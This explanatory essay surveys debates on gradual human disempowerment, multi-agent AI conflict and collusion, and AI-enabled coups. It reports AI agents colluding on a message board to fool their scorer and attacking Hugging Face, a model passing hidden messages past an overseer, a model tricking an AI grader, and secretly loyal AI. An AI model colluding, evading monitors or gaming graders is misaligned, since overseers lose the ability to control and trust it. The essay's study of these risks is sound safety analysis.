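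Kulveit adds that income can belong to people in name only. Britain's tax office collects money on behalf of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. On culture, he objects that Davidson treats consumers' wishes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. For example, anonymous posters with hardly any money can influence what a billionaire believes.

One reader made a good counterargument about culture. The French court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because few writers were as witty. AI makes witty writing easy to produce, so groups that want humans to stay in charge might need only one per cent of the world's content-writing AI to produce work as engaging as everyone else's. Their message should then prevail if people prefer it.

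### Whom an institution's AI would serve

Kulveit's most distinctive reply is that companies and governments will align their AI to the institution's interests. Davidson and Greenblatt picture a president or chief executive giving orders to an AI, but Kulveit thinks people in such positions are often closer to servants of the institution than its masters. In his view, if a government's AI serves the government as a whole, officials could end up merely approving the AI's decisions, with no human in real control of the state. If the AI instead serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

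Davidson asked why the humans at the top would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would ignore the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Both questions are fair, and the historical evidence does not support Kulveit's side. British monarchs did keep their titles while losing power, but another reader pointed out that this did not happen quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. If rulers lose power to AI in the same way, the result will look more like an ordinary AI takeover.

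David Krueger, another co-author, thinks leaders could see the danger and still fail to avoid it. A leader might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then does as it pleases. As more people accept such bargains, others find it harder to refuse, because they have to keep up in the short run to have any influence later. Rivals may also fail to agree because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Davidson thought the story involved misalignment, since a leader could hand over to a loyal AI that would keep representing him. Krueger denied this, saying the trade-off comes from the leader's situation.

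A defender of the paper gave Greenblatt a simpler version of the same worry. Two groups compete, and the one with more power at the end of the week survives. Group A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Group B asks for as much power as possible on the condition that its humans are certain to stay in charge. That condition leaves group B with less power, so group A wins, and group A's humans are no longer in control.

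Greenblatt questioned why only one group can survive, and identified what seems to be the real disagreement. He expects keeping AI loyal to take a one-time investment of time and money, after which a human-controlled group grows as fast as any other. The defenders expect supervising AI and ensuring its loyalty to take time and money indefinitely. In the illustration, the growth gap closes after ten years under Greenblatt's view, leaving people with 85 per cent, and never closes under the defenders' view.

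Davidson and Greenblatt make the stronger case against total disempowerment, since nobody in these exchanges explained, step by step, how the most powerful people alive would lose their position while they owned AI that served them. But Davidson accepts that ordinary people could lose most of their economic and political power once their work has no value. He also credits the paper with showing how this could happen without anyone planning it, as elites let markets and cultural change continue unchecked. A coup using obedient AI would also concentrate power, but only if someone decided to attempt it.

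### Whether obedient AI would be enough

A LessWrong reader argued that corrigible AI would completely solve the problem. The reader meant "corrigible" in a strong sense, probably also Yudkowsky's, in which the AI is an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than servants carrying you in a sedan chair. People with such AI would stay competitive because they would in effect be more capable themselves. The reader admitted that nobody yet has a technical plan for building it.

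One of the paper's authors replied that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve collective problems. Suppose several small states are in an arms race and each has a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make threats they cannot take back. The weaker states might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement because they expect to lose out under it eventually. The author was not certain, and thought the answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

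He also imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city, some of them with honest human lawyers. The lawyers do their best, but other people in the city care only about growth, and the monkeys' side gets relatively poorer. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. The analogy depends on somebody in the city working for no monkey, an assumption Davidson and Greenblatt question.

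People may also not want good advice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise, which he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom." Someone may prefer to keep a cherished belief or to avoid trouble this year, and an obedient AI will help with that. Byrnes also notes that solving some problems requires nearly everyone to cooperate. If half the officials at an agency ask their AI how to fix a harmful rule and the other half ask how to follow it without embarrassment, the rule may well survive.

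The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is more pessimistic than the paper. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. He divides the problem into two phases. People first have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then have to find a stable way to control the future while AI is better than they are at almost everything. In his scenario, each person, company and government gives its AI more freedom to avoid losing to competitors that do the same, so humans can lose control even if no AI disobeys, revolts or conspires.

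The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that humans were never really in control, and said he saw no good argument that AI systems around the world would collude against them. Mowshowitz answered that the scenario doesn't involve collusion. He argues that competition among AI systems makes things worse for people because nobody is then in a position to protect them. He also denies that humans will own most AI for long, since many owners will choose to set their systems free to pursue a goal. This assumes that freedom to act by itself transfers wealth, which Davidson disputes. An AI can make every decision about a fund and still pay the profits to its owner.

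### Remedies and their limits

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring human influence with indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes or the complexity of new laws. They suggest limiting AI's influence through taxes, restrictions on what AI can own, and required human oversight. To strengthen people's influence, they propose faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems in line with human values.

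"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI will work mostly as stopgaps. Each limit gives up some economic value, and the more it gives up, the greater the reward for getting around it. A country that keeps humans in charge may also fall behind one that does not. Mowshowitz adds that an AI could pay a person to own property on its behalf, and that human overseers will approve decisions they don't understand if they know they may be replaced for slowing them down.

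Davidson replies that a slow problem leaves time to respond. He argues that people will understand it much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help, so he would leave most of the work until then. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks that asking an aligned AI to solve gradual disempowerment could work, and is a much better plan than asking an unaligned one to solve alignment. But he worries that people may already have taken irreversible steps by then, such as releasing powerful AI systems to everyone.

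Gradual disempowerment only partly meets the standard for a hard problem, which is that the obvious remedies fail even under generous assumptions. It would remain a problem even if AI obeyed the institution that runs it, and it may remain one even if every person had a loyal AI. It probably would not if those AI systems were also wise and easy to trust, and people listened to them.

### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

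Most of the argument is about AI that can replace people throughout society, so evidence from today's systems can test only parts of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large study of whether AI assistants weaken their users' control over their own lives. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, also took part.

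The team says that a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, talk them out of caring about the forest, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill counts only if the skill was part of understanding, judging or acting well, so a driver who relies on GPS is not disempowered.

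The researchers usually could not see what users did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the conversation's potential to disempower them. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Even low rates matter at scale. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 was severe, there would be 50,000 severe conversations daily.

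The problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked the AI to write every line of their romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and seemed to copy the answers word for word. Others treated the AI as a master whose permission they needed. In a few cases the researchers found evidence of actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had said were true, and some regretted sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

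Two further results suggest that users' immediate reactions can reward disempowering AI, whereas Davidson expects consumers to reward AI that helps them flourish. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies so that developers can train an assistant towards the better ones. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. These results are weak evidence about the long run, when users may notice the harm and change their habits.

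Moderate and severe cases also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers do not claim that the models caused the rise. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the AI more.

Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, but they suggest a link to gradual disempowerment, which concerns economies and states. Before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members have stopped using their own judgement, important work will reflect human values less and less. They did not test this. A person who relies on AI for every text message can still vote and own shares, and a careful user who keeps using their own judgement can still lose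 a job to AI.

The best sign of the economic steps would be a lasting fall in labour's share of national income. That could not settle who is right, because Davidson predicts it too. The two sides disagree about who would receive the money instead, so the test between them is whether profits from AI-run businesses keep reaching human owners who can decide how to spend them.

### The pessimists' picture of the problem

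Around 2022, Kulveit told Yudkowsky that his way of thinking about AI was "fundamentally discrete". Yudkowsky imagines weak systems that can neither kill everyone nor help with alignment, followed by strong systems that can do both. Kulveit expects mostly continuous change, in which people align AI step by step and keep correcting it. A reader of the 2025 paper suggested that this older disagreement explains much of the newer one. If there is no single moment when alignment is solved and people can hand over the remaining work, systems that look well aligned could still push society off course over decades.

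This helps explain why *AGI Ruin* contains nothing like gradual disempowerment. In a world with one critical try, there is no long period in which many obedient AI systems compete and people slowly lose influence. A successful pivotal act would also remove some of the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's picture can make the alignment-first argument that people will either be dead or have an aligned superintelligence to help them before the problem matters.

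Kulveit's concession to Davidson weakens the second half of that answer. He agrees that an AI carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prevent gradual disempowerment, but Yudkowsky has ruled out building such an AI on the first try. The other route, corrigible AI, leaves people to decide how to use it. Davidson, Greenblatt, Kulveit and Kulveit's coauthors are debating whether people could then keep their influence, and Yudkowsky's standard for success does not depend on the answer.

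## Conflict and collusion among AI systems

Researchers in the field of cooperative AI study questions such as whether loyal AI diplomats would end an arms race or compete to make threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes dangers that arise only when several advanced AI systems deal with each other, and sets aside the problem of aligning a single system. The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Lewis Hammond works, published the report in February 2025, and Kulveit is one of its many co-authors.

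### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together to reach it. In conflict, agents whose goals partly differ end up with one result when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared fishery. In collusion, AI systems cooperate when people want them to compete or to check each other.

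Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations may already have colluded. Many stations began using them in 2017, and researchers later found that the algorithms had raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations. The algorithms seem to have learned to keep prices high. Their developers need not have intended this, because a program designed to increase profit can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

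To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment with AI drivers. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. American drivers move to the right to let an ambulance pass, while Indian drivers move to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. In each test, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described a road scene to both drivers, and each chose what to do.

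The models failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Each driver had learned a rule that works well in its own country, and the failures came from combining the two rules.

The experiment was small and used models that are now old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where they have to act in a split second. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. Those failures come from what the agents stand to gain, so more capable agents could make them worse.

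### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries.** One agent knows something that another needs to know. The owner of a good used car may be unable to convince a buyer that it is good, so they miss a sale that both would have wanted.
- **Network effects.** Small errors can spread and grow as they pass between systems. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.
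- **Selection pressures.** Training and competition can favour agents that deceive or take revenge, especially if developers reward an agent for doing better than others.
- **Destabilising dynamics.** Systems that react to each other can form runaway loops. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, partly because trading algorithms exploited the imbalance and made it worse.
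- **Commitment and trust.** Agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise miss out on good deals, but agents that can do so may also bind themselves to carry out threats.
- **Emergent agency.** A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, as when termites build a mound that no single termite could build.
- **Multi-agent security.** Attackers can divide a harmful job among several systems. In one test, a capable but cautious model and a weaker, less restricted one each produced vulnerable computer code less than 3 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Together they produced it 43 per cent of the time.

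### Why serving each user well is not enough

Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean single-user alignment. They argue that aligned, capable agents can together produce a disaster even if their goals are very similar, citing Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), among others.

They give a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town, lets its user choose later, and cancels the rest. The user would be happy, but if every assistant did this, nobody could get a table, and restaurants that had turned people away would be half empty. People rarely do this now because making that many bookings is a nuisance. Many other arrangements also work only because human time and effort are limited, and capable assistants would remove those limits.

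Sharing fish stocks, keeping air clean and maintaining military restraint can all pose the same problem. Each party benefits if everyone holds back, but gains even more by holding back less than the others. An AI that serves its user better will exploit this more efficiently. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in simulations where they had to share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the best model, the shared resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases.

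AI systems could also help people cooperate by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. But an actor who gains from a conflict has a reason to use AI to win it, so better AI will not automatically lead to more cooperation.

### A dispute over a prize

Two perfectly loyal AI systems may fight because one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each 20. A wins 40 per cent of fights if it is weak and 80 per cent if it is strong. A knows which it is, but B knows only that A has a 60 per cent chance of being weak.

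A weak A can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 from fighting, and a strong A can expect 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60. B can therefore sensibly either offer 60, which both types will accept, or gamble on 20, which only a weak A will accept.

| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B gets on average | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | 40 | 0% |
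| 20 | A accepts and B keeps 80 | A fights and B averages 0 | 48 | 40% |

The low offer is better for B, so an AI that serves B well will make it and accept a 40 per cent risk of a fight. Compared with offering 60, B gains 8 on average and A loses 24. The remaining 16 of A's average loss is wasted, because a fight destroys 40 and happens 40 per cent of the time.

A strong A cannot get a better offer just by saying that it is strong, because a weak A would say the same thing. Greater intelligence alone would not help B, because B already makes the best choice it can with what it knows. B would offer enough to secure peace only if the chance of a weak A were below one half, since the low offer would then earn it less than 40. Hammond and colleagues say that these failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them.

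### Promises that nobody can keep

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposes a research programme on failures of this kind. Jesse Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. He draws on political scientists who study why states go to war even though war harms both sides. He thinks the two most plausible explanations for why rational parties would fight are private information, as in the dispute over the prize, and the difficulty of making credible commitments.

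To illustrate how a settlement could work, he describes two countries that dispute a territory and both trust a computer simulation of the war they would fight. If the simulation gives one country a 40 per cent chance of winning, they can draw lots with those odds and give the whole territory to the winner. Each has the same chance of getting the territory as in a real war, and neither suffers the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw could still attack, so the countries also need some way to bind themselves to the result.

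This can be a problem even when nobody has a secret. Suppose everyone knows that A is weak today but will be strong next year. If B fights now, it gets 40 on average. If B waits, A will accept nothing less than 60 next year and may be able to take nearly everything, because B can expect nothing from fighting a strong A. Both would prefer a permanent 50-50 split to a fight today. But B knows that A can do better by breaking the deal once it is strong, so B has a reason to attack now.

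An AI system might be able to show that it will keep a promise, such as a promise to delete a secret after using it, which no person can do reliably. Hammond and colleagues warn that the same ability makes threats more effective. Victims of ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay, would be more willing to pay if the attacker could prove that payment would unlock the files.

A commitment may also be convincing only if nobody can cancel it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as "Dead Hand" so that it could launch its nuclear weapons even if its leaders could not give the order. The system was meant to deter an attack, but it also made a mistaken launch harder to stop. Governments could similarly gain bargaining power by handing decisions to AI systems they cannot overrule.

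### Threats and outcomes worse than extinction

Clifton is also concerned about a race to make commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. Each driver wants to do this first, but if both do it at once, they crash. AI systems, or the people who run them, may similarly try to commit to a demand and a threat before anyone else does.

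Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a rational threatener would prefer never to do it. It may still have to, because it bound itself in advance to make the threat believable, or because it wants future victims to believe its threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that deliberate harm by powerful agents is one of the largest sources of expected future suffering. Threats are one way this could happen. An extortionist threatens to do whatever its target most wants to prevent. If the target is an AI that cares about the welfare of others, the most effective threat may be to create huge numbers of beings and make them suffer. If an AI carried out such a threat on a large scale, the result could be worse than human extinction, which would end everything people value but would not fill the future with suffering.

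Nobody knows how likely AI systems are to end up in conflict over threats. If others can see that an agent never gives in to threats, they have little reason to make them, and powerful AI systems might all become agents of this kind. But refusing every threat is also a commitment, and an agent that made it would face the worst result if the other side had already committed to punishing refusal.

Clifton discusses another proposed defence, in which developers give an AI a "surrogate goal" of preventing something harmless, in addition to its real goal. An extortionist could then gain just as much by threatening to cause the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. The AI would have to care about the surrogate goal enough to attract threats, without letting it distort the rest of its behaviour.

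A future in which some people survive as hostages would still meet Yudkowsky's bar for success.

### Items 34 and 35

Yudkowsky discusses groups of AI systems in two items of his list, both in a subsection on schemes he thinks will not work. In item 34 of the edition on MIRI's website, he argues that humans cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

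Item 35 is about plans to keep AI systems safe by making them check each other. Yudkowsky thinks these plans will fail once the systems can reason about each other's code, because a group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. The designer need not know what the checker wants, and the checker only has to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky says a human-level intelligence could not do.

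He adds a simpler version for readers who distrust the theory behind this. The designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and a superhuman checker. The checker would recognise the code and approve the design, while the people watching would see only a plan for tiny machines.

These items are about collusion. If superintelligences can always reach a deal, wars between them and threats being carried out are not much of a danger, and people are in danger because the AI systems cooperate with each other. His plan for survival also leaves less room for conflict, since a pivotal act would prevent rivals from building their own AI. Clifton agrees that a single dominant actor would, at first sight, reduce the chance of conflict, but he doubts the answer is so simple, since international relations scholars have long disagreed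 about which distributions of power are safest.

### Agents that can read each other's code

The theory behind item 35 begins with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

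In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player instead hands in a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. If both hand in a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by handing in something else. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. This version is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing will fail to cooperate if one has an extra space.

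MIRI's researchers worked on a sturdier version, which Mihaly Barasz and five colleagues, including both Yudkowsky and Christiano, described in 2014 in "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". One of their programs, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. FairBot never cooperates without such a proof, so no program can exploit it.

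Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. Their cooperation follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate, even if their code looks quite different.

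This result supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, that agents with different goals can cooperate without a shared history, any concern for each other, or a court to enforce their agreement. It also explains why humans would be left out. A person cannot hand over a readable copy of their own mind or check a proof about a mind far more complicated than theirs.

The theory assumes that the programs are short and have as much time as they need to search for proofs. Hammond and colleagues consider mutual transparency a promising basis for trust between AI systems, but noted in 2025 that it had no practical uses yet.

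### What verified code would leave open

Suppose A and B can read and verify each other's code perfectly. This could end the secrecy about A's strength in their dispute over the prize. Even if A's strength depends more on its weapons than its code, B could check that A's code makes it report its strength honestly, so B would never offer 20 to a strong A by mistake.

The two would still have to agree on a division. Peace saves them 40 in fighting costs, and nothing in the example determines who gets it:

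| | A would get from a fight | B would get from a fight | A's share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is weak | 20 | 40 | anywhere from 20 to 60 |
| A is strong | 60 | 0 | anywhere from 60 to 100 |

Reading each other's code does not narrow these ranges. For any division within them, both sides could run programs that accept it and fight over anything else. Neither side could then do better by changing its program, so every such division is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind. This matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is an obvious choice. In item 35, Yudkowsky simply has the staple maker offer half the universe. An even split is a natural choice for two AI systems that need each other equally, but much less so for 20 that differ in strength.

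In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a partial answer for agents that disagree about what is fair. An agent that receives a demand it considers unfair should sometimes accept it, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose A is weak and would get only 20 from a fight. B thinks it is fair to split the savings from not fighting equally, which gives A 40. A thinks it is fair to split the prize equally, and demands 50. A gets 50 when B accepts and 20 otherwise, which averages 40 if B accepts two thirds of the time, so B should accept slightly less often than that. This protects B from exploitation, but the two will still fight more than a third of the time if they honestly disagree.

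Verified code also makes it more tempting to commit first. Suppose B installs a program that offers 20, never offers more, and fights if A refuses. If a weak A reads this program before committing to its own, its best option is to accept. A would have done better to install a program demanding 60 before B committed. But if both install these programs without first reading the other's, they will fight, although both would have preferred almost any deal. Clifton notes that transparency can both prevent and encourage such commitments. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

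Yudkowsky could reply that superintelligences would foresee all this and agree on a way to divide gains before anyone committed. They might, since all of them would lose from a fight. But they would also know that the method determines who gets more, so they could disagree about the method for the same reason they disagree about the division.

Item 34's claim that people would have no part in a deal between superintelligences is plausible, because people could not verify the deal, but its claim that there would always be a deal is less certain. Conflict between AI systems is also a hard problem, because loyalty, great intelligence and perfectly readable code can each fail to prevent it. A war between superintelligences could kill everyone on Earth even if no side wanted to harm people.

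### Whether early systems could reason this way

Christiano helped prove the result about FairBot, but he expects early systems to be too messy for such reasoning (his 23rd disagreement with Yudkowsky). FairBot is a few lines long and follows an explicit rule, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody knows how to prove what it will do in a new situation.

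He also argues that a plan to make AI systems check each other does not have to rely on what they want, because developers can use training to select a checker that is good at finding real faults in another system's work. On this view, Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the systems would want to collude and training could not produce a useful checker despite that.

But AI systems might collude without any proofs. Hammond and colleagues point out that many agents run on the same few models, so an agent may often be dealing with a near copy of itself. It could then decide to cooperate because the other agent will probably make the same choice. AI systems may also pass hidden messages in ordinary text. In a 2024 experiment by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5.

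### Evidence from experiments

Recent experiments have found both conflict and behaviour that could undermine oversight. In a military simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, language models ran eight countries. All five models they tested escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available and the simulation could start from neutral conditions. This shows that models sometimes escalate when they don't need to, but it is weak evidence about superintelligences, which might be much better at bargaining.

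Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the group, and let later generations inherit the strategies that had done well. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60 per cent. All three faced the same incentives, so the difference seems to come from how each model was trained. This is encouraging for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which wants to reduce the risk of conflict by designing AI systems to be more cooperative.

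A tendency to cooperate could also make collusion easier, and AI systems may attack their overseers even without cooperating with anyone. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents, such as news stories and scientific papers, that mentioned ways to trick language models with hidden instructions. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to trick the scorer in 4 per cent of cases, and sometimes got 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when told that the scorer was a person. Nobody had asked it to cheat, though the researchers had deliberately taught it that such tricks exist.

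### The message board of July 2026

The largest example so far arose in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the computer security skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems.

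Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together on the board to find a way to fool the program they expected to score them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers".

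Agents sometimes duplicated each other's work or came into conflict, and recruiters pressured others to take risks for the group. After some messages turned out to come from impostors, agents worked out a way to sign their messages cryptographically. Despite these problems, the investigators judged that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. The year before, Hammond and colleagues had found no clear example of dangerous emergent agency among advanced AI systems. This case seems to be at least a partial one.

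The incident supports Yudkowsky's warning in item 35 more than his explanation of it. AI systems that people had tried to keep apart found each other and worked together against the process meant to judge them. This counts against the idea that developers can easily prevent collusion by cutting off communication. But the agents cooperated by writing messages, asking for help and mostly trusting the replies, rather than by reading each other's code or proving anything about each other.

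Christiano seems to have been right to object that early systems would not cooperate through formal reasoning about code, but they cooperated anyway. The incident did little to test his other argument, that training can select a good checker, because the agents were trying to get around an automated scorer they had misunderstood, not checking each other's work.

The incident is weaker evidence for item 34, which is about superintelligences with different goals. These agents ran on a few of OpenAI's models, had similar tasks and could nearly all cheat in the same way, so they had little to bargain over. A closer test would use agents built by different companies, working for rival users, with a prize they could divide in many ways and a real penalty if they failed to agree.

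## Misuse and seizure of power with AI that obeys

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without being asked. Two other dangers would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. A few people could use obedient AI to take over a country, or, if many people had access to it, any one of them could use it to cause a disaster. Limiting access to powerful AI makes a disaster less likely but a takeover easier, so the two problems are hard to solve together.

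### Why rulers have needed other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. This dependence spreads power through society, because soldiers can refuse orders, officials can talk to journalists and workers can strike.

The same dependence makes coups difficult. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone who joins a coup early will probably end up on the losing side. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to stop the rest of the army from intervening, but plotters still need people to believe that the coup will succeed.

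Davidson and his co-authors focus on AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They argue that a person with such AI could seize power without human helpers. Gradual disempowerment could unintentionally weaken the same check on power, the need for other people's help, but here someone exploits that weakness on purpose.

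### How AI could replace the helpers

Leaders could openly demand AI that puts their orders first, a trait the report calls singular loyalty. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country, and the head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but give no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. If he gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

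Better guidance is hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, courts, legislators and the president may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may not know enough to judge. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for staying within the law. If AI replaces those operators, it will sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal. Commanders may not want to buy weapons that do this.

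Corrigibility does not solve the problem and could make it worse. An AI that lets its operators change it would also let a president's technicians remove its objection to coups. An AI that resisted such changes would be a better defence against a tyrant, but nobody could repair it if its values were wrong.

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a spy. Forethought's researchers think it would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, who could have AI systems build in the loyalty without any employee knowing. Such a loyalty would already matter in the military. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that advanced models serve millions of personnel on classified networks and support targeting.

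Someone could also gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could extend the leading project's advantage, and governments may merge projects for security. Inside a project, executives might demand versions that have no safeguards and that other employees cannot use. A person with this access could get expert help planning a coup, hack into the army's robots, or secretly build weapons in automated factories.

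### One path to a coup

The report combines all three dangers in a story about an invented official called Nathan Reeves:

1. In 2030, the US government merges advanced AI development into one project and gives Reeves broad authority over it.
2. The project builds an AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
3. He begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
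4. His AI workforce builds this loyalty into the next generation of systems, and each generation passes it on. Outside testers cannot find it, because the project is far ahead of them.
5. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves.
6. The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

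No AI disobeys Reeves in this story. The people who might have stopped him lost their jobs in the second step, before he thought of a coup. A careful inspection of the tanks in the fifth step would probably come too late, because the AI that designed them was already loyal to him and could pass the tests.

Davidson himself sees weak points in stories like this. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with its host Daniel Filan, he points out that somebody might keep a copy of the model and discover the loyalty five years later with a better test. Records of the training data might survive too. An automated army would probably contain hundreds of different AI systems, and contractors would review their designs, so controlling all of them through one model might be impossible.

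A president has an easier route than a company's leaders, because he can act openly and claim legal authority for each step. Davidson therefore thinks the company's leaders face a higher technical hurdle. He is especially worried about autocracies such as Russia and China, where the ruler has completed much of the process of seizing power before AI arrives.

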